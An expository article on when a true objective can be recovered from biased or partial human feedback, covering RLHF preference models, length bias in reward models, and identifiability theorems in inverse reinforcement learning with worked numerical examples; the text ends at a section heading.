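# When a True Objective Can Be Recovered from Biased and Partial Human Feedback

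## What does it mean to recover an objective from feedback?

Recovering an objective from feedback means inferring what people want from what they choose, rate or demonstrate. Economists have long done this with purchases, a method they call revealed preference. In machine learning, the best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour instead, for example inferring what a driver cares about from a record of their driving.

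Human feedback is never a perfect report of what the person wants. Raters get tired and skim, they like confident prose, and they approve code they have not run. The true objective is what the person wants, and a distortion is anything that makes the feedback differ from a faithful report of it. Most of the theory assumes that a true objective exists and describes the conditions under which someone who sees only the distorted feedback could still work it out.

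Recovering the true objective is necessary for someone who wants to know a demonstrator's preferences, but not for every use of feedback. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an engineer who only wants to copy a demonstrator's behaviour can accept a wrong account of the demonstrator's motives, as long as the copying improves.

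### Rewards, policies and comparisons

The usual vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting over time. At each step, the decision-maker is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns each action in each state a number for how good it is. In some versions, the number also depends on the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward for each step it is delayed. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step is worth 9 now. The value of a policy is the average discounted total reward it brings, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

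Work on language models usually uses a simplified Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action, with many methods treating each prompt as a separate problem. No further steps follow the response, so there is no need for a discount factor.

To get from rewards to comparisons one needs an assumption about how people compare. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

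$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. The rater picks the higher-reward answer 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from an older idea in the study of choice, in which the rater's impression of each answer is its reward plus a random error, and the rater picks the answer with the higher impression. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are those given by the formula.

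The formula also works in reverse. If raters prefer A 73% of the time, the logarithm of the odds, 0.73 to 0.27, gives a reward gap of about 1. The raters' inconsistency makes this possible. Take three answers with rewards 3, 2 and 0, and compare them with a second set of rewards, 3, 1 and 0. A rater who never errs ranks the answers identically in both cases, even though the two objectives differ. A coin flip between the best and worst answers is worth 1.5 on average, which is less than the middle answer in the first case and more in the second. The choices of an error-prone Bradley–Terry rater reveal the difference, because the middle answer beats the worst one 88% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove the general version and warn that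 it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of the reward gaps.

### What unlimited data would settle

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 73 choose A. The best guess at the reward gap is 1, but a true gap anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.44 could easily have produced that count. With 10,000 comparisons and the same share choosing A, the range shrinks to roughly 0.95 to 1.04. This is an estimation problem, and collecting more comparisons solves it.

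Identification concerns what can be learned from unlimited data of a given kind. The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term in 1949, in a passage quoted in Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022). Koopmans imagines that the investigator knows the probability distribution behind the observations, which no finite sample can fully reveal, and asks what still could not be inferred. Manski adds that solving an identification problem takes stronger assumptions or a different kind of data, not more data of the same kind. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) distinguishes statistical inference, which is about "how" to learn from data, from identification, which is about "what" there is to learn. For a standard statistical model, its condition for identification is that the map from the unknown quantity to the distribution of the data be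 one-to-one, so that no two values of the unknown produce the same distribution.

Applied to human feedback, this gives a scheme that covers nearly every result in the field. There is a true objective $R$. A rater model $f$ turns it into feedback, and the learner sees only the output:

$$R \;\longrightarrow\; f(R)$$

Here $f(R)$ might be a full table of preference probabilities, or the policy of a demonstrator whom the learner has watched forever. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of this feedback can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. Skalse and Abate use this test to sort all possible reward functions into groups. A learner with unlimited data finds the right group but cannot use the data to choose among its members.

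The identified set contains all the objectives that fit unlimited data of the given kind equally well. The objective is identifiable if this set has only one member, but we may still learn a good deal from the data if it has more. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) gives an example in which an economist wants to know the average share of their budgets that people spend on clothing, but has a survey that records only the share they spend on food. If the average share for food is 30%, the average for clothing must be between 0% and 70%. A bigger survey would make the 30% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the range for clothing.

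### Differences that usually do no harm

Strictly speaking, the Bradley–Terry model never identifies a reward function. Rewards of 3 and 2 give the same 73% probability of preferring the first option as rewards of 103 and 102. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one reference action makes the best-fitting reward unique, but the number chosen is a convention, like setting zero altitude at sea level.

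Adding the same constant to every score is harmless because the same answer still comes out best. Skalse and colleagues' general test is that ambiguity is harmless when every objective in the identified set leads to the same result in the use at hand. In RLHF, raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would not change any predicted comparison either. This doesn't affect the choice among answers to one prompt, but it means that a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is no evidence that the first answer is better.

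Multiplying every reward by 10 also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Comparisons can reveal the scale of the rewards only if the noise level is known, as in the formula above, which fixes it at a standard level. If raters' consistency is unknown, strong preferences in a careless rater look the same as weak preferences in a careful one, and only the product of reward scale and consistency is identifiable.

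Adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number usually leaves the best policy unchanged. But if a policy can choose how long an episode lasts, adding 1 to the reward of every step makes longer episodes more attractive. Scaling the reward matters when the objective includes another term. RLHF systems commonly subtract a penalty for diverging from the original language model, so doubling all the rewards is equivalent to halving the penalty. In problems that unfold over time, the best policy also stays the same under potential shaping, which shifts reward between earlier and later steps.

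### Quality plus length

Now a case where the ambiguity does harm. Raters are supposed to judge answers by quality, but they also give a bonus for length. Write $q$ for an answer's quality, $\ell$ for its length in hundreds of words and $b$ for the bonus per hundred words. What drives the raters' comparisons is the sum

$$s = q + b\,\ell$$

Answer A runs to 100 words and answer B to 300. In unlimited comparisons, raters choose B 73% of the time, so the sum for B exceeds the sum for A by exactly 1. B is 200 words longer, which means that its advantage in quality is $1 - 2b$. Without knowing $b$, one cannot even tell which answer is better:

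| Bonus per 100 words | Quality of B minus quality of A | Better answer | Share of raters choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | B | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0 | neither | 73% |
| 1 | −1 | A | 73% |

Adding more answers does not help either. Comparisons among $n$ answers determine $n-1$ gaps in the sum, but the unknowns are $n-1$ gaps in quality plus the bonus. Each further answer adds one equation and one unknown, so there is always one equation too few. For any number $k$, adding $k\ell$ to the quality of every answer and subtracting $k$ from the bonus leaves every sum unchanged. The identified set consists of the quality functions obtained this way for all values of $k$.

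We can still recover part of the objective. When two answers have the same length, the length bonus cancels, so the comparisons show which answer is better and by how much. But they don't determine how to rank a short answer against a long one, which is the ranking a length bias would corrupt.

The example is realistic. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers findings from several preference datasets in which annotators tend to pick the longer response, and from several studies in which reward models' scores rise with length independently of content quality. Every row of the table predicts the annotators' preference, so that preference alone does not show why longer answers win. Raters may be lazy, or longer answers may explain more.

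Practitioners who want to remove the length bonus therefore need information from outside the comparisons. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) assumes the same split of the total reward into a quality part and a length part, and adds a length penalty when training the reward model. The penalty may well help, but the comparisons don't show how large it should be. Another option is to treat whatever part of the score rises with length on average as bias. This works if quality and length are unrelated, but otherwise it penalises thoroughness. Corrections can also overshoot, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some state-of-the-art reward models now penalise verbosity. The test used mathematics questions, where an answer can be padded or cut heavily and remain correct. Correctness there depends on the mathematics rather than the raters, so it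 is a new kind of data in Manski's sense.

A weaker assumption supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose we are confident only that raters never dislike length and that the bonus is at most 0.4 per hundred words. Then B's advantage in quality lies between 0.2 and 1, so B is the better answer, though we don't know by exactly how much. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends this kind of reasoning to scientists generally and criticizes many of them for preferring exact numbers based on assumptions they cannot defend. A reward model that outputs a single score per answer also gives an exact number, whether or not its assumptions can be defended.

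### Where recovery goes wrong

If the developers had learned the true bonus from a separate experiment, they would have a correct rater model and could subtract the bonus, leaving only the harmless constant undetermined. But as the example of the error-free rater showed, even when we know exactly how someone chooses, several objectives with different consequences can fit their choices. Theorists of inverse reinforcement learning study how large this ambiguity is. Econometricians have worked on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, in which they infer people's utilities from sequences of decisions.

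If the developers know that there is a bonus but not its size, the rater model is unknown, and they must learn the distortion along with the objective. In general, this is much harder than finding one missing number. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved impossibility results for learning both the objective and the distortion from a single stream of behaviour. Several fields have looked for ways around this problem. Statisticians who work on measurement error combine several error-prone measurements of the same thing. Research on causal representation learning, which tries to find the separate factors that generate a body of data, often relies on data collected under changed conditions. Economists who study inconsistent choice vary the frame, meaning the order, default or wording of the options, and see which choices stay the same.

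Or the developers may not have considered length at all, and may treat the comparisons as plain reports of quality. Their rater model is then misspecified. In Skalse and Abate's version, people produce feedback through one function, $g$, while the learner assumes another, $f$, and infers an objective that would have produced the observed feedback if $f$ were correct. They think some misspecification is practically unavoidable, because a full account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would have to answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. They add that there has been comparatively little research on how much misspecification inverse reinforcement learning can tolerate.

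Neither more data nor a good fit protects against a wrong assumption about the length bonus. If the true bonus is 1 per hundred words but developers assume it is 0, the Bradley–Terry model will still match the comparisons perfectly. It will continue to predict correctly that 73% of raters choose B, even though A is the better answer.

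## How much can be recovered when the rater model is correct?

Even with a correct rater model and unlimited data, several objectives may fit a person's behaviour. How much this matters depends mainly on whether the learned reward will be used to make decisions in the environment where it was learned or in a new one.

### Behaviour without mistakes

Take a person who always acts optimally. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. For every action $a$,

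$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The matrices $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ give the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy and under action $a$. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state under the policy. So the inequality requires the policy to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that action $a$ leads to.

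A constant reward always passes this test. If every state has the same reward, any behaviour is optimal, so an observer who sees only optimal behaviour can never rule out that the person is indifferent to everything. Amin and Singh group this ambiguity with changes of scale and zero point, which no experiment can remove either, and they think it is mostly superficial.

They worry more about genuinely different objectives that produce the same behavior in one environment. Suppose someone in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or square y is too, but less so. The person's behavior in this maze fits both possibilities. If the same person goes to y in a different maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the observer learns something about how the two rewards compare.

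### Why mistakes help

If we know what kind of errors a person makes, those errors reveal how strong their preferences are, as they did in the Bradley–Terry model. For behaviour over time, the usual counterpart of that model is entropy regularisation, which assumes that the person maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight $\lambda$, for spreading probability across actions. This is a somewhat plausible model of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who picks a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because the faster route is so sensitive to a single mistake.

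The resulting policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\right),\qquad Q(s,a)=f(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The frequencies of two actions in the same state give the difference in their $Q$. Unfortunately, $Q$ mixes the immediate reward with whatever the action leads to later. A person may take an unpleasant action often because of where it leads, and the frequencies alone don't separate the two reasons.

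Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly how much this costs. They assume that the observer knows $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and the transition probabilities. For an observed policy that takes every action with some positive probability, the reward functions that fit are those of the form

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s)$$

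with $v$ an arbitrary function of the state. The first term comes from the data, and actions the person takes rarely get lower numbers. The second subtracts what the action is worth for the future, and the third adds the value of the present state. Taking logarithms in the policy formula and rearranging gives the same equation with the true value function $V$ in place of $v$. What the theorem adds is that any other $v$ works equally well. Write down any number you like for each state, and there is exactly one reward function under which those numbers are the correct values and the person behaves exactly as observed.

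The proof subtracts $v$ from the decision problem's true value function under this reward function. Because of discounting, the largest difference is at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it cannot be positive. By the same argument, the smallest difference cannot be negative. The difference is therefore zero everywhere.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy supplies $k-1$ independent numbers per state, since the probabilities must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one for each state. With 10 states and 4 actions, the policy supplies 30 independent constraints on 40 unknown rewards, leaving 10 free numbers.

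If nothing follows the action, $\gamma$ is effectively 0 and the middle term vanishes. The remaining $v(s)$ is a constant for each state, which in RLHF is the harmless constant for each prompt. So if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, one-step feedback is close to the best case for recovery, and problems begin when actions affect later states.

### Two rooms

A person moves between a left room and a right room. In each, the person can stay or switch. Let $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, and suppose the person does each half the time in both rooms. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693, and the theorem lets us choose $v$ freely:

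| Choice of $v$ (left, right) | Left, stay | Left, switch | Right, stay | Right, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| (0, 2) | −0.693 | −1.693 | 0.307 | 1.307 |

With $v=(0,0)$ the reward is constant, and the person flips a coin because nothing matters. (The constant is negative only because it offsets the bonus for spreading out choices.)

With $v=(0,2)$, the person cares a good deal about which room they are in. In the left room, switching brings 1 less than staying, but being in the right room is worth 2 more from the next step on, which is worth 1 now. In the right room, switching brings 1 more than staying but forgoes the same 2 on the next step. The two effects cancel in both rooms, so this person is also equally likely to stay or switch.

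Now suppose a person with each of these reward functions is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9. The indifferent person still switches 50% of the time. For the person who values the right room, being there is still worth 2 more than being in the left room, because they collect 2 more by starting there, whichever room they go to next. In the left room, the advantage of switching is now $-1+0.9\times2=0.8$, so this person switches 69% of the time.

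This second observation rules out the constant reward and also determines the gap in value between the rooms. If $x$ is that gap, the log-odds of switching from the left room at the new discount factor are $(0.9-0.5)\,x$. An observed switching rate of 69% means log-odds of 0.8, so $x=2$. Only an overall constant remains undetermined.

### When a second set of observations is enough

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose we observe two people who have the same reward function but differ in their discount factors, or who face different transition probabilities. Then either no reward function fits both, or exactly one does, up to an added constant. The theorem needs the two decision problems to be "value-distinguishing". This means that if two functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ satisfy

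$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

for every state and action, at least one of them must be constant. Each side of the equation is a change to the reward that would leave behaviour in one of the two problems unaltered. The condition therefore rules out any change, other than a constant, that would escape notice in both. It fails, for example, if actions have no influence on what happens next.

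The condition is usually easy to meet in theory, because with three or more actions per state there are more equations than unknowns. The extra equations also provide a partial check on the assumptions, since if the two people have different objectives, there may be no reward function that fits both.

Cao and colleagues warn that recovering the reward in practice also requires the linear equations to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policy do not become large errors in the reward. In the two-room example, the reward is formally identifiable whether the discount factor is raised to 0.9 or to 0.51. At 0.51, however, the person who values the right room switches from the left room 50.5% of the time. Telling that rate apart from a coin flip with reasonable confidence takes about 40,000 observed choices, whereas about 30 would be enough for a rate of 69%.

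Two people who share an objective and differ only in patience are also hard to find, but some situations already contain the needed variation. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) studies problems that end after a fixed number of steps, with deterministic transitions and an unchanging reward function. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and to a known reward at the end. Under mild conditions on the environment, behaviour until the deadline identifies the reward up to a constant.

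A deadline helps because the future affects choices less as the deadline approaches. Suppose the two-room problem lasts for two steps. Nothing follows the last step, so the person who values the right room then switches from left to right only 27% of the time, while the indifferent person still does so half the time. Choices on the last step therefore reveal the immediate rewards within each room, and choices on the step before reveal the difference between the rooms. Cao and colleagues show that, with deterministic transitions, $d+1$ steps are enough if the person can remain in the starting state and can reach every other state within $d$ moves. In the two-room problem $d$ is 1, so two steps are enough. The argument depends on the reward staying the same over time. If the reward can change at every step, the choices again leave the function $v$ free, now with a separate value for each state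 at each time.

Instead of adding observations, one can restrict the reward. Suppose we know that the reward depends only on the room, and not on whether the person stays or switches. This rules out the reward functions built from $v=(0,2)$ and from any other $v$ in which the rooms differ, so a coin-flipping person must be indifferent between the rooms. For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues show that rewards of this kind are identifiable up to a constant exactly when a chain of choices links all the states. Two states count as linked if the person can choose between them from some third state or from one of the two. A job in which a night shift always follows a day shift does not meet this condition. Adding a fixed amount to the reward of every day shift and subtracting a suitably larger amount from that of every night shift would not change the worker's choices.

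### Many chosen environments

An observer who has no mistakes from which to measure strengths of preference needs more environments. Amin and Singh ask how many are needed when the experimenter can design them freely and the reward depends only on the state. Their procedure begins by pairing up the states and letting the person choose within each pair. One action keeps the person in the current state for good, and the other takes them to its partner. One environment can test every pair at once, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.

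Next, for each remaining state, the person can either stay there or accept a gamble between the best state and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the person is roughly indifferent. If that happens at a 30% chance of the best state, the state is worth 0.3 on a scale from worst to best. The coin flip that distinguished a middle answer worth 2 from one worth 1 worked the same way. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated error. By this count, measuring 1,000 states to within 0.01 would take about 27 environments.

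The procedure recovers the reward up to scale and an added constant, unless the true reward is constant, in which case any behavior is optimal and the procedure may return any reward. Amin and Singh acknowledge that such control over someone's environment is unrealistic. They also simulated an experimenter who can only put up walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. With a single maze, their best estimate was still wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

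### Harmless at home, unlimited elsewhere

The terms in $v$ in the formula of Cao and colleagues are an instance of potential shaping, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and change the reward to

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Each step adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to the reward, and the next step subtracts $\Phi(s')$, which is the same amount after discounting. Everything cancels except $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which the policy does not affect, so the ranking of policies does not change.

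Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on the next state as well, which creates another ambiguity. If an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 5 and 5 have the same average as rewards of 10 and 0, so a person who decides by averages behaves the same under both. Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping and redistributing reward among outcomes without changing the average are the only ambiguities for an entropy-regularised person. The same is true of a Boltzmann-rational person, who, unlike the entropy-regularised person, evaluates each action as if they would make no mistakes afterwards.

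Neither change affects the ranking of policies in the environment where the data came from, so every reward function in the identified set ranks them there as the true objective does. If the person always acts optimally, the observer can recover which policies are best, provided the person sometimes takes each of the equally good actions, but cannot rank the other policies except in trivial cases.

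However, Skalse and Abate prove that if the learned reward is used in a new environment where the transition probabilities differ in even one state, the identified set contains rewards with different optimal policies there. They also measure the distance between such rewards on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Whatever the true reward, the identified set has a diameter of 1, the maximum. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, as long as actions affect what happens next.

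It may seem odd that a tiny change could do so much. Suppose a shortcut leads to road A or road B with equal probability, and the alternative is a main road worth 10. Three reward functions give the following picture:

| Reward on A, on B | Average when A has probability 0.50 | Average when A has probability 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,005, −995 | 5 | 25 |
| −995, 1,005 | 5 | −15 |

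At equal odds, all three predict the same behaviour. When the odds shift by one percentage point, one of them favours the shortcut and the other two favour the main road. Larger rewards would make the disagreement arbitrarily large.

The theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards. If we know that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, moving one percentage point of probability can change an action's average immediate reward by at most 0.2. The table therefore suggests reading the theorem as a reason not to rely on the data alone to guarantee transfer, since outside knowledge can still provide some protection. When the probabilities change a lot, modest rewards are enough to do damage. For example, if the door between the two rooms is locked, both actions leave the person where they are. The person who values the right room should then never choose "switch" in the left room, but the indifferent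 person may choose it.

But the main reason for wanting a reward function is to use it in new environments. Cao and colleagues make this point with the economist Robert Lucas's critique of economic forecasting, which holds that people's decision rules change when economic policy changes, so a forecaster needs to know what those people want. The guarantee covers the case in which the reward is least needed, because a learner who will only ever act in the original environment could in principle copy the person's policy instead.

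In the theorem about two sets of observations, watching the person in a second environment is informative because rewards that agree in the first environment diverge in the second. For the same reason, we cannot know how the person would act in the second environment if we have watched them only in the first.

### Asking for comparisons instead

People can also compare recorded stretches of behaviour. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge each stretch by the reward it contains, their comparisons can reveal things that watching them does not. In the two-room example, a person could compare one step of staying in the right room with one step of staying in the left. Someone who values the right room would choose it 73% of the time, because the reward gap is 1, while someone who is indifferent would choose it half the time. This one type of comparison therefore separates two objectives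 that can't be told apart by watching behaviour at the original discount factor, even indefinitely.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a constant as the only ambiguity in ordinary preference-based learning with one objective. That is true of each stretch's total score, but how the total divides among the steps can also be ambiguous. If people only compare complete trips from home to work, nobody can tell whether the reward comes at the bridge or at the office door, because every trip that crosses the bridge also ends at the door. Comparing shorter stretches makes the reward easier to locate, but it depends more on people judging the stretch itself and ignoring where it leads. A rater who takes the future into account would prefer the step in the right room 88% of the time, and a learner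 unaware of this would infer a gap of 2.

The result also depends on having a single objective. Drago and colleagues let people label two options as incomparable, for instance when one drive is faster and the other safer, and they represent a person's preferences with a separate score for each objective. In their model, the label probabilities depend only on the sum of the gaps between the two options' scores and on how spread out those gaps are. Swapping the scores for speed and safety changes neither, so one cannot tell from the labels which score belongs to which objective. With three or more objectives, some ways of blending the scores even change which options are better on every objective while leaving every label probability the same.

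### When the person discounts in a known but inconsistent way

So far we have assumed exponential discounting, which uses a fixed discount factor. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, fits people better. Under this rule, people's preferences can reverse as time passes. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of joining a gym. Joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising on the next step has a reward of $-16$, and the benefits on the step after that have a reward of $30$. With $k=1$, the whole plan is worth $-1-8+10=1$ beforehand, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth $-16+15=-1$, so going home looks better.

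The person's behavior depends on both the discount rule and how they handle the reversal. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. All three have the same objective, so the rater model has to specify which type the person is.

Suppose we know both the discount rule and the type. For naïve and sophisticated people who make Boltzmann-style mistakes, Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity is a modified form of potential shaping, again with one free number for each state. They have no exact result for the resolute type, whose behaviour in a state can depend on when they reach it.

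The free numbers can matter a great deal here, because one natural reason to learn such a person's objective is to help them act on it more consistently. Take a naïve person with $k=1$ who joins the gym 73% of the time and, having joined, exercises 27% of the time. At the standard noise level, both of the following objectives predict exactly this, with going home worth 0:

| Joining | Exercising | Benefits afterwards | Worth of exercising once joined, at a steady discount factor of 0.9 |
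|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −16 | 30 | 11 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | −0.2 |

On the first line, the person would gain a lot from exercise but fails to follow through. On the second, they enjoy signing up and are right to go home. A helper who wants to correct for impatience should push them towards the gym only in the first case, but can't tell from their behaviour which case it is, even knowing their bias exactly. Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is typical. In nearly every environment with a bounded length, behaviour under one discount rule leaves the reward too ambiguous to determine the optimal policy under exponential discounting, except possibly when the two rules give the next step the same weight relative to the present.

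### Assumptions about the shape of the reward

If more data of the same kind won't help and new conditions are unavailable, the learner can make an assumption about the reward, commonly that it is a weighted sum of a few features. In the two-room example, suppose the reward is some amount for being in the right room plus an amount for switching that is the same in both rooms. This rules out the reward built from $v=(0,2)$, because switching lowers that reward by 1 in the left room and raises it by 1 in the right. Only constant rewards remain.

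For rewards of this form, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error in the feature weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Four times as many demonstrations therefore roughly halve the error. But their measure of error gives more weight to differences in the feature weights that change the fit sharply, and ignores those that don't change it. If two features always rise and fall together, the estimate can converge at this rate while the division of weight between them remains unknown.

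Other assumptions can be used to choose among the rewards that fit, without ruling the rest out. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, consider rewards that may change over time, where the ambiguity is worst because $v$ is free at every step. They look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each period for as long as a single reward function can explain it, and they prove that it finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time. When the features are unknown, they look for a reward that needs as few of them as possible. This means minimising the rank of a matrix, a hard problem for which they use a standard approximation.

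It may be sensible to assume few changes for a person whose goals are mostly stable. But several reward functions can fit the same period, and the algorithm then picks one. It also places each change as early as the data allow, though explanations with equally few changes may place it later. For example, it might date a change in someone's preferences to March when the data are equally consistent with May.

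## Can a person's biases and objective be learned from the same behaviour?

The helper in the gym example knew how the person discounted the future, but a helper usually wouldn't. Someone who keeps eating cake may love cake, or may want to be healthy and lack willpower. The helper then has to work out both what the person wants and how well they pursue it from the same behaviour.

### Any objective fits any behaviour

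In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the mapping from a person's objective to their behaviour a planner. A planner is the same thing as a rater model, and it includes all of the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. It takes a reward function $R$ and produces a policy $p(R)$. The learner sees only the policy and tries to infer both the planner and the reward function from it. A planner–reward pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

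To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Their first theorem is that, for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner turns $R$ into $\pi$. This is true because a planner that produces $\pi$ from every reward function also produces it from $R$.

So the identified set for the cake eater contains every objective, including loving cake, hating cake and wanting stamps. Wanting stamps fits the behaviour if the person's planner responds to every objective by eating cake.

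In the two-room example, watching the person in a second environment removed most of the ambiguity. Observing more environments can't help here, because the learner already knows the person's policy for every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a helper in this position cannot guarantee that its regret will be less than half of the worst possible regret.

### Three explanations of the cake

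Suppose that every morning the person makes a salad for dinner, and every evening they eat cake instead. Most of us would say that they want to be healthy but give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other kinds of explanation, which they call degenerate and which fit any behaviour whatsoever:

| Planner | Reward | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: makes salad in the morning and eats cake in the evening, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
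| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for making salad in the morning and for eating cake in the evening, 0 for anything else | Make the salad and serve the cake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for making salad in the morning and for eating cake in the evening, 0 for anything else | Prevent both |
| Gives in to temptation | Health matters more than the taste of cake | Make the salad and hide the cake |

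The indifferent planner contains the whole policy, so the reward explains none of the person's behaviour. With the greedy planner, the reward contains the policy instead. It is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation, so they never make a mistake. The anti-greedy pair reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward, so the person fails at everything they attempt.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

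These explanations look contrived, so we might hope to rule them out by preferring simple ones. Scientists rely on this preference, known as Occam's razor, when they draw a smooth curve through a few points that infinitely many curves would fit.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Suppose the shortest pair compatible with someone's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits. A program that contains this pair needs only one short instruction to compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more instructions turn the policy into the indifferent planner ("ignore the reward and return this policy") and add a reward of zero. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the indifferent pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The greedy pair needs a loop that finds the action with the highest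 reward, and the anti-greedy pair needs a couple of minus signs as well. All three are therefore always within a few instructions of the simplest compatible pair.

A sensible pair also has an opposite of about the same length. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

because the two minus signs cancel. If the sensible account of someone is that they pursue health imperfectly, a few more instructions give an account on which they pursue illness and are bad at it in just the right way.

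The length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language that abbreviates the sensible pair to "0" and needs very long programs for all the others. Occam's razor would then favour the sensible pair, but only because the language's inventor already knew which pair that was. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by assuming a "reasonable" language, one in which the conversions above add at most a small number of bits. Ordinary programming languages should qualify, though what makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem.

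Other measures of simplicity don't help much. A penalty for slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, because its planner doesn't use the reward and so runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

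### Is the sensible explanation really longer?

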